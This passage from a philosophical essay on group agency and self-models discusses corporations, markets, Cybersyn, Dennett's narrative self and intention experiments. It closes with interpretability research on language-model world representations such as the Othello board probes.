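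List and Pettit's procedure is a condition for a group to make consistent statements, whereas Ismael also asks whether those statements draw on a model of the group's situation. Neither requirement guarantees the other. An appeal court can keep its rulings consistent for decades with very little information about the state of the country, because its record covers only its own commitments. Ismael's idealised ship has an excellent model of its surroundings and its own position, but it makes no statements that could contradict one another. A company usually needs both, because it has to keep its promises to customers compatible and track its cash, stock and competitors.

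### The decision structure of a company

Peter French, an American philosopher, made a related proposal in 1979 in *The Corporation as a Moral Person*. He argued that a company can have intentions because it has what he called a corporate internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which shows who holds which position and who answers to whom, and a set of rules, usually part of company policy, for recognising when a decision is the company's and not just that of someone who works there.

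In French's example, three executives of Gulf Oil decide whether the company will join a uranium cartel. Suppose all three vote yes for different reasons. One expects higher profits, another wants to please his superior, and the third is tired and wants to go home. If they hold the right positions, followed the procedure and acted in line with established policy, French would still say that Gulf Oil joined for a reason of its own, such as its policy of protecting its profits.

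French used this to argue that companies can be morally responsible for what they do. His account also bears on control, because it gives a way to tell a company's acts from those of its staff. If a Gulf Oil driver uses a company lorry to move his sister's furniture, the act is his own because the company didn't decide to do it.

French's structure specifies who may give orders and which orders count, but not what information they are based on. A company could follow all its rules and still decide everything by guesswork. French therefore explains how a group can make decisions as a group, but leaves open whether it has the map that Ismael would look for.

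### Critics who say that only members act

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of a group's beliefs is shorthand for the beliefs of its members. On his view, "the working class is determined to resist a law" means that all or most workers are determined to resist it. Pettit's workers are a counterexample, because their company approves the pay sacrifice although all of them oppose it. Quinton's account can be wrong in the same way about any group that derives its conclusions from premises it has already accepted.

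A more careful critic can accept this and still explain everything by citing individuals. The result follows arithmetically from the workers' votes on each condition and the procedure that they or their predecessors chose. A machine with three smoke detectors and three heat detectors could sound an alarm when a majority of each kind was triggered, even if no corner of the building had both smoke and heat. Nobody would say that this gave the machine a mind. A mismatch between a group's verdict and its members' opinions is therefore not enough to make the group an agent.

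*Groups with Minds of Their Own* requires the group to keep its judgements and act on them, in addition to the mismatch. But *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* challenges the mismatch itself. In what it describes as the first empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social scientists to group minds, it finds no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It also finds some sign that people expect less rationality from a majority vote than from a person. It concludes that research on combining judgements is relevant to how to design institutions, not to what kinds of thing exist.

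Strategic voting is another difficulty. In the contract case, Judge A believes that there was a contract but doesn't want the defendant held liable. Under the premise-centred procedure, an honest vote from A would lead to what A considers the wrong result, so A votes that there was no contract. Two of the three judges now deny the contract, and the defendant is not held liable. Officially, the court believes that no contract existed, although two of its three members think that one did. An observer who treats the court as a single reasoner will look for a legal argument behind this belief and won't find one, because the belief results from A voting to get the outcome A wanted.

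The critics are right that a group has no powers except those its members exercise, and Pettit agrees that no group could exist without members. They disagree about which facts explain what the group does. When members vote sincerely and the group builds on its past decisions, the record of those decisions explains its actions better than the members' current wishes do, much as the plotted position explained the ship's heading better than the helmsman's reasons did. When members manipulate the procedure, their individual aims explain more. The same court could therefore be a group agent in most of its cases and a contest between individuals in a few.

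### Plans that nobody follows

Critics of French also objected that official structures don't reflect how companies really make decisions. An organisation chart may show a strategy committee at the top while two old friends make the important decisions over lunch. A company's staff may never have read its five-year plan, mission statement or risk register.

A company's published explanations are poor evidence that a plan controls its actions. Ismael suggests in a note that accuracy may matter little in the records companies use to explain their actions to shareholders. An annual report can present a series of improvised reactions as a strategy, so at most it shows that the company has a way of speaking to outsiders.

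Cases where the plan and local judgement conflict would provide better evidence. Suppose a chain of bakeries forecasts each branch's sales centrally, and a typing error changes one branch's forecast from 300 loaves a day to 3,000. If ten times as much flour arrives and the manager hires extra bakers, the plan directs the branch. If the manager orders the usual amount instead, it doesn't, at least when the forecast looks absurd. A smaller error, from 300 to 360, would be a fairer test because nobody would notice it. Researchers could also introduce a harmless change, such as a new display target sent to half the branches at random, and compare what the two halves do.

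Investigators can also gather evidence without an experiment by checking whether money and staff move when the plan changes, whether documents that cite the plan date from before the decisions they explain, and whether managers who ignore it face any consequences. A company's routine activity doesn't have to pass through the plan each day. Ismael counts the CIA's covert operations as acts of the American government although the legislature doesn't pass them. By the same reasoning, a branch's daily baking can belong to the company if head office can step in when needed.

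A spreadsheet error at the bank JPMorgan Chase came close to an unplanned intervention test. In January 2012 the bank changed how it calculated the risk of a large portfolio managed from London. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the correct answer is 2/5, or 0.4, but the spreadsheet gave 2/10, or 0.2. The bank concluded in a report a year later that this error had probably made the portfolio look safer than it was. The reported risk fell by about half, to well under the limit, and the traders then enlarged positions that eventually lost more than $6 billion.

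An error in the bank's model of itself therefore seems to have affected what the bank did. The evidence is imperfect, because the new method differed from the old one in other ways. The trading office had also pushed for the new method, so the people the figure was supposed to restrain had helped to produce it. The figure also set a limit on trading without determining which trades the bank made.

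### How prices do without a centre

The free market is one of Ismael's examples of self-organization, and the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic explanation of how it works in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that nobody has all the facts about an economy, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and that knowledge is worthless by the following week. Hayek was responding to economists who thought that a central board could collect all the facts and calculate the best use of the economy's resources.

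Hayek's main example is tin. Suppose the world produces 100 tonnes a week and three firms use it:

| Firm | Tonnes a week | Most it would pay per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | 40 | £30 |
| Can maker | 40 | £20 |
| Toy maker | 20 | £12, because it could use zinc instead |

Tin sells at £10. Then a mine floods, and production falls to 80 tonnes. Buyers bid the price up past £12, and the toy maker switches to zinc. Demand is now 80 tonnes, which matches the supply. The firm that could most easily do without tin has given it up, although none of the buyers knew the others' alternatives and the toy maker may never have heard of the mine.

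Now suppose that the mine doesn't flood, but a new firm wants 20 tonnes and will pay up to £25. The price again passes £12, and the toy maker again switches to zinc. Users of tin can act on the price alone and, as Hayek emphasises, don't need to know which of these has happened.

Like the chemical signal that gathers slime-mould cells, the price combines many causes into one quantity. It is not a map, because nobody can tell from a price of £13 where the mines are or who uses the metal. There is also no process that compares the price with a goal for the economy as a whole.

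Hayek's first claim is that there are too many facts for a central office to gather and process in time. Faster computers weaken this claim, and large retailers now track the stock of thousands of shops every day. His second claim is that much useful knowledge never takes a form that anyone could send to an office. More computing power doesn't help here, because some of that knowledge doesn't exist yet. The toy maker, for example, may not find out that zinc would work until the price of tin forces it to experiment.

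Prices also leave out harms that producers don't have to pay for, such as the illness that smoke from a tin smelter causes its neighbours. Ismael notes that self-interested behaviour adds up to the collective good only in special circumstances, and that even then the collective good is never calculated. A self-governing group at least has a procedure in which somebody can ask what would be good for the group as a whole.

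Most economies combine central direction with markets. Inside a firm, a manager moves workers between departments by telling them to go, without offering higher pay. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using the market has costs, such as those of finding suppliers and negotiating contracts. Firms are thus centrally directed parts of a system that has no centre. This makes a well-run retailer limited evidence against Hayek, because its planners can look up market prices for flour, diesel and labour, which a board planning the whole economy would not have.

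### A central model for Chile

In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile had taken over many companies and needed a way to manage them. Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help. In a project called Cybersyn in English, they tried to build a central model of the nationalised economy that would be only a day or so out of date.

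Factories were to send a few figures each day by telex, a network of machines that exchanged typed messages over telephone-style lines. Cement works and textile mills measure their output in different units, so Beer converted the figures into ratios. Suppose a cement works produces 600 tonnes a day, could produce 800 with its present equipment and staff, and could produce 1,000 if the managers removed its bottlenecks. Then

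productivity = 600/800 = 0.75

latency = 800/1,000 = 0.80

performance = 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

A textile mill could report the same three ratios, so the centre could compare the two. This is synthetic unity in Ismael's sense. A computer in Santiago compared each new figure with the recent trend and flagged unusual changes.

Beer didn't want the centre to run the factories. A warning went first to the factory concerned, and was to move up to the next level of management only if the factory didn't solve the problem within an agreed time. This design was far from the bureaucracy that Ismael describes as the extreme of self-governance, in which the central office regulates every activity. The plans also included a simulator for testing policies and an operations room with seven swivel chairs, whose armrest buttons changed the displays on the walls. The displays looked automatic, but designers had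 to prepare the slides by hand.

In October 1972 the owners of Chile's lorries went on strike against the government, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government used the telex network to find out where there were shortages, which roads were open and which lorries were still available, and to send back instructions. Flores helped to set up a command centre in the presidential palace, linked to separate centres for areas such as transport and energy. In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the standard account of the project, the historian Eden Medina reports that the network carried about 2,000 messages a day at the height of the strike. According to an often repeated claim, the government kept essential supplies moving with about 200 lorries while some 40,000 stood idle.

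The government survived the strike, which ended in early November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The network's contribution is hard to judge because volunteers and soldiers also kept goods moving. The telex machines and the people who read the messages were the parts that helped. The operations room was not yet finished, and the simulator never guided policy. The strike therefore shows that collecting reports in one place can help a government in an emergency, but it didn't test whether a computer model could steer an economy.

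Central control is also unusually well suited to an emergency. For a few weeks, the government had one overriding goal, to keep food and fuel moving, and the facts it needed, such as a blocked road or an empty depot, could fit in a telex. In ordinary times an economy has millions of goals, and much of the knowledge is the kind Hayek described. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out how it would perform in ordinary times.

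### One place to intervene

A centre also makes an organisation easier for outsiders to influence. Ismael imagines a legislature that wants Walmart to stop selling bullets. It can give the order to the head office, and the company's administration will carry it out in each shop. A market, like an ant colony, has no head office, so anyone who wants to change what it produces has to alter conditions for many buyers and sellers, and the right conditions may be hard to identify.

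Something like her example happened nine years after she published it, although the pressure came from the public rather than a legislature. In September 2019, a month after a gunman killed more than 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, the company's chief executive announced that its shops would stop selling handgun ammunition once they had sold their stock. That one decision changed what thousands of shops sold. The company expected its share of the American ammunition market to fall from about 20% to between 6% and 9%. Other sellers were free to carry on, and customers could still buy handgun ammunition from them.

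The contrast is less sharp for interventions that don't aim at a particular result. A government can raise the price of petrol at every pump by taxing a few refineries, and a central bank can affect millions of loans by changing one interest rate. But neither can use these means to control what a particular driver or borrower does. They change the conditions everyone responds to, as someone might by dampening the soil around a termite mound, and then have to wait to see the results.

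If an organisation has a single centre of control, outsiders can use it to attack the organisation as well as to influence it. Ismael attributes the resilience of guerrilla armies to their lack of central control, which leaves an enemy no headquarters to capture. A company with a strong centre is easier to regulate than a market, but for the same reason it is easier to mislead, bribe or hold to ransom. If the centre is weak, an order from outside will reach the head office but will not be carried out in the rest of the company. A legislature that orders a company to clear bullets from its shelves, and later sends inspectors to the shops, will therefore learn how well the head office controls the shops as well as whether the bullets are gone.

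## The human self: does the inner narrative steer or only report?

Most people keep up a running inner commentary on what they are doing, why, and what they will do next. Ismael thinks this commentary belongs to a self-model that helps steer the person. In the passages she criticises, Dennett treats it more like a press release, which the brain writes for an audience while other processes move the body.

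### No headquarters in the brain

In *The Origins of Selves*, Dennett (1989) rejects two pictures of the self. In the older one, from Descartes, an immaterial ghost controls the body as a driver controls a car. Many people who stopped believing in the ghost replaced it with a special part of the brain, a "Central Headquarters" that directs the rest. Dennett objects that this headquarters would itself have to understand reports and make decisions, and we would still have to explain how it did so.

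Dennett calls the imaginary room where everything comes together the Cartesian Theater. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), he explains that the eyes turn light into nerve signals and that no later stage turns those signals back into colours for an inner spectator. Theorists have to divide the spectator's work among simpler parts, down to neurons that have no access to the whole. Thoughts and perceptions compete for influence over the rest of the brain, and no scheduler decides what a person thinks of next.

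Dennett compares the "you" that keeps your mind on a task to what engineers call a virtual governor. Each electrical generator in a network has its own governor, which holds its speed only roughly. When the generators are linked, they pull one another towards a common speed that is steadier than any would hold alone. Suppose each of 100 generators would typically drift 0.5 cycles a second from its target, independently of the others. If linking makes them all run at their average speed, the typical drift falls to 0.5/√100, or 0.05 cycles a second. The network behaves as though one very good governor controlled it, but that governor has no location. Nobody could change the network's speed by altering one stored value, as a navigator can change a ship's course by moving a mark on a chart.

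The boldest statement of the view is in *Speaking for our selves* (1989), an article on multiple personality disorder by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and Dennett. They set out the case that no "proper-self" exists and that none of the selves people describe, including their own, corresponds to anything in the head. They support this with a comparison to a termite colony. But the article also compares the self to a head of state who speaks for a nation, and a head of state usually has some influence.

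### A centre of gravity for stories

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, gives a more positive account, comparing the self to an object's centre of gravity. A centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour, and nobody could find it by taking the object apart. If someone opens all the full drawers of a filing cabinet, its centre of gravity moves forward, and the cabinet tips over once that point passes its front edge. The centre of gravity helps to explain the fall, though it doesn't push anything. Dennett calls it "a theorist's fiction" and thinks the self is another, the point around which the stories that a person and others tell about her cohere.

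He illustrates this with a machine that writes novels, the latest about a character called Gilbert. If engineers put the machine into a robot with a camera, Gilbert's adventures might begin to match the robot's, so that when someone locks the robot in a cupboard, Gilbert calls for help in the story. Readers can follow Gilbert's life and even let him out, but they would not find Gilbert himself in the robot's circuits.

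In *Artifactual selves* (2016), a later reply to a critic, Dennett calls a self of this kind "not an illusion, but rather an abstraction". He compares it to the Equator and a centre of gravity, but also to dollars, poems and software. These comparisons suggest different answers to whether the self controls anything. The Equator does not move anything, but changing a computer's software changes what the computer does. If the self is an abstraction in the way software is, it could help steer a person, much as a virtual map could steer Ismael's ship.

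Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, argues that Dennett realised only part of the potential of his centre-of-gravity analogy. Sebo keeps the idea that the self is an abstraction but centres it on a person's psychology instead of her story. The difference matters when her story doesn't match her psychology. Someone may describe herself as generous for years while having the habits and feelings of a miser, and her friends will predict her behaviour better from the habits.

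### The intentional stance

Dennett accepts useful fictions because of his general theory of belief and desire, which he began to publish in 1971. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. An engineer could predict a chess computer's moves by calculating the voltages in its circuits, which is the physical stance. A programmer could predict them from what each part of the program is for, which is the design stance. An opponent uses the intentional stance, assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and so expects it to take an undefended queen. Dennett holds that if this stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense there is.

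Dennett also denies that any threshold separates systems that really have beliefs from those that only behave as if they did. We might say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. But someone could connect the same switch to a pump and a water tank, and then its "belief" would be about the water level. As the thermostat gains sensors for sunlight and open windows, and the ability to order fuel and close the blinds, fewer and fewer interpretations fit what it does. Dennett thinks that no single addition makes it begin to represent the room.

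Ismael writes that when a system develops an internal point of view and makes decisions from it, its unity is real, "not the as-if unity attributed to the anthill" by an onlooker. This distinction doesn't need to be sharp. Ants that subtract one stored displacement from another, and robots whose map is made of behaviours, are hard to place on either side of a sharp line. The difference can be gradual and still be large between the extremes, as it is between the ship and the termite mound.

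The intentional stance is a method for predicting behaviour, so it can't settle whether the inner narrative guides a person or merely accompanies what she does.

### Three ways to connect a story to action

Ismael describes three systems to make this difference explicit. In a self-organizing system, separate senses feed directly into separate motor systems. A navigating system steers by a central map, as the ship does. In the system she attributes to Dennett, the map and deliberation produce only talk, while other subsystems move the body.

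This talk-only arrangement is like a ship whose officers plot its position, debate its course and radio their decision to nearby vessels. But the speaking tube to the wheel is blocked, so the helmsman steers by what he sees from the window. If he is competent, the announcements will usually match the ship's movements, and listeners will assume the officers are in command.

| System | What the self-model influences | Result of changing only the self-model |
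|---|---|---|
| Self-organizing | There is no self-model | The test can't be applied |
| Navigating | Movement and talk | Both change |
| Talk-only | Talk | Only the talk changes |

Ismael argues that Dennett is committed to the talk-only system. Dennett agrees that the brain pieces together a coherent account, centred on the self, from scattered information. He calls the machinery that does this the Joycean Machine, after the inner monologues in James Joyce's novels. If he also insists that human behaviour arises the way a termite colony's does, then the machine's output cannot help produce that behaviour.

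### Is the machinery idle?

Such a machine would take a lot of resources to build and run. Ismael objects that evolution doesn't usually produce something so demanding if it brings no benefit, a principle that Dennett himself has often defended.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because talk itself can be useful. A good excuse may save a friendship, and a convincing account of a quarrel may win allies. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have argued that human reasoning evolved largely to persuade other people and judge their arguments. A narrative could therefore be worth having for its social benefits even if it never guided its owner's movements.

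Ismael has a better argument in her account of memory. She argues that people keep a record of their own past, rather than relying only on knowledge of their present situation, because the record lets them make promises, take on commitments and carry out a long plan in stages. A promise is useful to others only if it affects what the speaker later does. If someone said every week that she would bring food on Tuesday, but saying so had no effect on what she did, her neighbours would soon stop listening. So even if the narrative began as talk for an audience, there would be some pressure to connect it to action. The pressure would be weaker for gossip and excuses, because they concern what has already happened.

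Dennett's own writings also count against the talk-only reading. Ismael quotes a passage from *Consciousness Explained* (1991) in which the Joycean Machine settles disputes between parts of the mind. Dennett says there that representing things to ourselves makes us "self-governors or executives" to a degree that no other creature reaches. We work out policies in advance and strengthen our resolve by reminding ourselves of them. Even *The Origins of Selves*, one of the texts Ismael regards as most radical, lists self-control among the purposes of telling stories about ourselves.

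His later work continues this strand. The "hard question" in the title of the 2018 paper is what something causes or changes once it has entered consciousness, and Dennett complains that researchers seldom ask it. He also says that the mark of responsible human agency is to recognise some of one's options and be able to choose among them. According to a short commentary by Downes (2014), *Daniel C. Dennett*, Dennett described neurons as "dumber than a termite" but thought that human brains differ from colonies because they evolved together with culture.

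Ismael's argument therefore refutes the part of his work in which human behaviour is like a colony's and the narrative does nothing to guide it. It does not challenge his denial that there is a headquarters, which she shares. By 2011 Ismael called his views "more equivocal" and suggested that he was really arguing against an inner object that is in control. She also mentions a proposal by the philosopher Rick Grush that deliberation resembles a program that many parts of the brain run together. It could guide behaviour without happening in any one place, provided its results feed back to those parts.

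### Velleman's narrator

The philosopher David Velleman takes up Gilbert in "The Self as Narrator" (2005). He accepts much of Dennett's account, including the idea that we make ourselves up, but denies that this makes the self merely fictional. He argues that we also act out the story, so we really are the characters we invent.

Suppose the robot has a tendency to keep its story true. It has about equally strong reasons to go to the library and to the workshop. It writes "Gilbert is off to the library", and because it tends to do what it has written, it goes. Writing the sentence led to the trip, rather than recording one already under way. In Velleman's view, people have this tendency because they want to make sense to themselves, and one way to do so is to do what they said they would. The narrator can only choose among things the person already has some motive and ability to do, so nobody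 can make herself a concert pianist by announcing it.

Ismael reaches a position similar to Velleman's. She argues that announcing a decision differs from reporting a fact, for an individual as for a jury giving its verdict. A woman who says "I'm going to resign" may be making up her mind, not predicting her behaviour. Ismael is mainly interested in how a decision draws on a map of the world, whereas Velleman is mainly interested in how an action fits a life story. A person could therefore meet Velleman's standard and still steer badly, by acting out a coherent story based on a false picture of her circumstances.

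One small experiment suggests that changing a self-description can change behaviour. In 1975 Richard Miller and colleagues had adults repeatedly tell one American school class that they were tidy, and another that they ought to be. The class told they were tidy dropped less litter afterwards. The study compared only three classes, including one that heard neither message, so differences between the classes themselves could account for some of the result.

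### When the story is wrong

The best-known evidence for a narrator that only reports comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients, known as P.S., two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, received a picture of a chicken's claw, and the right half received a snowy scene. When he had to pick out related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

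The shovel went with the snow, but the speaking half of P.S.'s brain had no information about the snow. Asked about his choices, he said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Psychologists call this a confabulation, an explanation that a person invents but sincerely believes. The case is unusually clear because the experimenters knew what had caused the choice. But few people have had this operation, and their brains were not typical even before it.

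Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found something similar in healthy people in 2005. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the volunteer had picked it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

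Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The total was no more than about 26% even when the researchers included people who said afterwards that something had seemed odd. Many participants explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Explanations of swapped and genuine choices were about equally detailed and confident. The researchers call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

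The experiment shows that people can sincerely give an explanation that can't be right. It doesn't rule out that they had good reasons for their original choice and forgot them. The stakes were also low, and few people expect a researcher to use sleight of hand.

Later work by the same group complicates the view that the inner narrative only reports. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political questionnaire. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, both that day and a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to argue for the altered position. The study comes close to an intervention test on a self-model, because the researchers changed a person's record of what she thought while leaving the political issues alone.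 But they measured only further answers, and a system whose self-model affected only what it said would also tend to keep its answers consistent.

### When a plan changes what people do

A better test must measure action. Since the 1990s, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and others have studied if-then plans, which link a situation to a response, such as "If it is Tuesday and I am leaving work, then I will go to the gym." In one early experiment, students agreed to write a report, within two days of Christmas Eve, on how they had spent it. The researchers asked some of them to decide when and where they would write it. About three-quarters of that group finished in time, compared with about a third of the others.

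Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006. The average effect was *d* = 0.65, meaning that people with a plan did better on average than people without one by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of results within a group). If people without a plan exercised for an average of 60 minutes a week, with a standard deviation of 40, an effect of this size would add 26 minutes. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan would do better than about 74% of those without one.

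Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer published a much larger analysis of 642 tests in 2024. The average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the kind of outcome, which means the average planner would do better than 61% to 75% of people who made no plan. Plans worked better if they had an explicit if-then form, if people rehearsed them and if people were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

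Effects in daily life can be smaller. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) studied employees at an American company offering free flu vaccinations at work. About 33% of those who received an ordinary reminder attended, compared with 37% of those also prompted to write down a date and time. General intentions also predict behaviour imperfectly. In a 2006 analysis of 47 experiments, Thomas Webb and Sheeran found that treatments that changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 changed behaviour by only *d* = 0.36.

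These experiments are good evidence that the self-model does more than produce talk. Researchers usually assigned people to the groups at random, and the difference between the groups was a sentence about the person's own future conduct. That sentence might merely tie a cue to a movement without involving a self-model, but the importance of motivation makes this less plausible. A new reflex should work about as well for someone who no longer cared about the goal. However, the experiments don't show that the plan and the goal are combined in anything as unified as a ship's chart.

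### How false reports and useful plans fit together

An if-then plan changes a person's response function at once. On Monday, before the woman makes her gym plan, leaving work prompts her to walk home. She makes the plan that evening, and on Tuesday the same cue prompts her to go to the gym. A habit would have taken much longer to form. In a 2010 study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues, a new daily action took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get.

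Once the plan is in place, she may carry it out without thinking about it. Gollwitzer describes this as handing control of the action to the situation. If a friend asks her on Tuesday why she is at the gym, she may say that she felt full of energy, and she may be wrong. The false explanation comes after the action, so it can't have caused it, and it doesn't undo what the plan did the evening before. Similarly, a ship's officers could log yesterday's turn incorrectly and still give the helmsman a correct course today.

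Confabulation mostly concerns the causes of past behaviour, and a brain that explains its past behaviour badly could still plan its future behaviour fairly well. Ismael suggests in a note that when people look back at a decision, they may care less about the reasoning that led to it than about whether they can endorse it and whether to repeat it. An invented reason may serve that purpose almost as well as the real one.

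This tolerance has a limit. If the woman thinks she snacks in the evening because she is hungry, when in fact she is bored, she may plan to eat a bigger lunch, which won't help. Nobody could steer by a self-model as unreliable about their location, abilities or promises as P.S.'s was about the shovel.

### Which acts are one's own

Ismael admits that people may govern themselves less, and rationalise more, than they suppose. Much of what people do each day is not deliberate, so Ismael proposes a weaker condition for an activity to count as their own. An activity is something I do, and not just something my body does, if I could deliberate about it and take control of it by deliberating. Walking to work while thinking about lunch meets this condition, but the movements of my white blood cells do not, because I cannot decide to direct them.

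"Take control" has to mean direct control. A man can speed up his heart by deciding to run upstairs, but this doesn't make his heartbeat an action. He can stop his breathing directly, by deciding to hold his breath. Ismael includes breathing among the things we do "more or less attentively", alongside typing, driving and arguing. She wants to replace the strict division between action and mere behaviour with a range of roles that deliberation can play.

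Habits test this condition because they can continue when they no longer serve a purpose. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was stale as when it was fresh, although they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, where they had no such habit, they ate less when it was stale. They also ate less stale popcorn in the cinema if they had to use their non-dominant hand.

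On Ismael's condition, eating the stale popcorn counts as something these people did, because they could have stopped at any moment. That seems right, since anyone who asked them to put the box down would have expected them to do it. But they acted on their preferences because they had to use the awkward hand, not because they decided to take control. "Could have taken control" therefore covers a wide range of cases, from a habit someone can drop as soon as she notices it to a compulsion she resists for an hour and then gives in to. The condition needs some measure of how easily a person can intervene by deliberating.

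The condition also needs a time scale. People take roughly a fifth of a second to cancel a simple movement after a signal to stop. If a typist's finger will strike a key in a tenth of a second, she can't prevent it, but she can stop before the next sentence. Yet it would be odd to say that she writes the letter but doesn't strike its keys. The natural fix is to apply the condition to the whole activity. A driver's instant swerve would then be her own act because she could have driven differently, or practised a different response, even though she had no time to reconsider the swerve.

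Even when deliberation could influence behaviour, it may rarely do so. Ismael compares some people to countries with ineffective governments. These people can reflect on what would be best, but they act on whichever appetite is strongest. Under her condition, their actions count as their own. This is useful for assigning responsibility but is little help in judging how much of their behaviour their self-model controls.

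### What reviewers said about self-governance

Ismael developed these ideas further in her 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free*. In a very favourable review of the same title, Hoefer (2016) says the book compares the self to a corporation with an executive committee, which extends her earlier comparison with a chief executive. He finds the role of conscious experience unclear. A corporation isn't conscious, and if the account relied on the consciousness of the committee members, it would put little people back inside the brain. Hoefer doesn't think this gap undermines the overall picture.

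In *Does physics make us free?*, Deng and Landsman also recommend the book but are more critical of this part. They find the comparison with corporations interesting but "assumed rather than argued for". Ismael's earlier papers do argue for it, using the ship and the three systems. The comparison is still imperfect, because neurons, unlike a company's staff, cannot understand a plan or object to it.

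They also question her account of the self. In the book's first chapter, *What Am I?*, Ismael discusses a story by Dennett in which surgeons keep his brain in a vat in Houston while it controls his distant body by radio. When the body dies, the brain gets another, and later a computer takes turns with the brain. The narrator can't decide where he is. Ismael concludes that a point of view is what moves around in the story, and that a self is simply the subject of one. Deng and Landsman reply that explaining how a brain constructs a point of view doesn't yet explain who occupies it. Ismael had already answered in a note to her 2014 paper that "you get the occupant for free", because going from "there is a point of view" to "someone has it" is only a change of grammar. Her answer will satisfy readers who want to know what steers a person, but probably not readers who wonder why people have conscious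 experience at all.

Their complaint that the book contains no cognitive neuroscience is more directly relevant to control. The experiments on if-then plans show that a resolution can change what people do, but they don't show how. Researchers have traced much of the path from goal to movement in the fruit fly, but nobody has traced a comparable path in a human brain, such as the one from deciding to go to the gym on Tuesday to walking there.

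## Language models and groups of AI agents

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It works in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can read and change every number inside the model, whereas nobody has traced a human decision from the brain to the legs. The intervention test is therefore easier to run in a language model than in any animal, provided someone can find out which of the numbers form a map.

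### A board inside a network

An early example came from Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. On each move, a player must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and then turns the trapped discs over. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million games of random but legal moves. The network received only lists of squares, such as E3 and F4, with no board, colours or rules. When it was given the start of a new game, its first choice for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time.

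Memorising games can't explain this. A game can open with any of four moves, and the researchers trained another copy of the model without any games that began with one of them. The move it ranked highest was still legal 99.98% of the time.

Researchers looked for a board inside the model by training a probe, a small program that guesses from the activations whether each square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, was wrong about at least 20% of squares. A slightly more complex probe was wrong about only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. A successful probe shows that an outsider can recover the board from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses the board.

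The researchers therefore edited the board encoded in the network's activations, without changing the list of moves the network had received. If three neighbouring squares are black, white and empty, Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. Once the activations are adjusted so that the probe classifies the white disc as black, the move is no longer legal on the altered board, unless it traps a disc in another direction.

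They made 1,000 edits of this kind and compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The choices averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each wrong choice counts as two errors because it also displaces a right one, so 0.12 errors means about six wrong choices per hundred positions. Another 1,000 edits created boards that no legal game could produce, and there the average was 2.59 errors without the edit and 0.06 with it.

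In one example, after a single edit, the next layer restored the disc's original colour. Repeating the edit at five successive layers worked best.

This board passes the intervention test, but it isn't a self-model, because the network predicts both players' moves and has no position of its own. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board after all if it labels the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. The network therefore records the squares in a fixed layout, but records each disc by whether it belongs to the player who moves next.

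### Maps and rules of thumb

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with several other language models, some first trained on ordinary text, and concluded that they also learn the board's layout.

In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that many units in the Othello network apply narrow rules to work out the board. For example, if B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is still empty when a player moves to A4. The network seems to use a large collection of these special cases, which usually add up to the right board, rather than the single procedure for all 64 squares that a programmer would write.

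Larger models also combine partial methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of units estimates that the answer is in the nineties, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that it ends in 5, and the model combines these results to get 95.

A collection of rules can still produce a map, as Toto's behaviours did, but the map may be inaccurate. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by their choices included streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced detours at about 1% of turns, one network failed on roughly a third of its journeys. With an accurate map, it could have planned a new route from wherever the detour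 left it. The theorems on world models apply only to agents that stay competent across many goals, so this result doesn't conflict with them.

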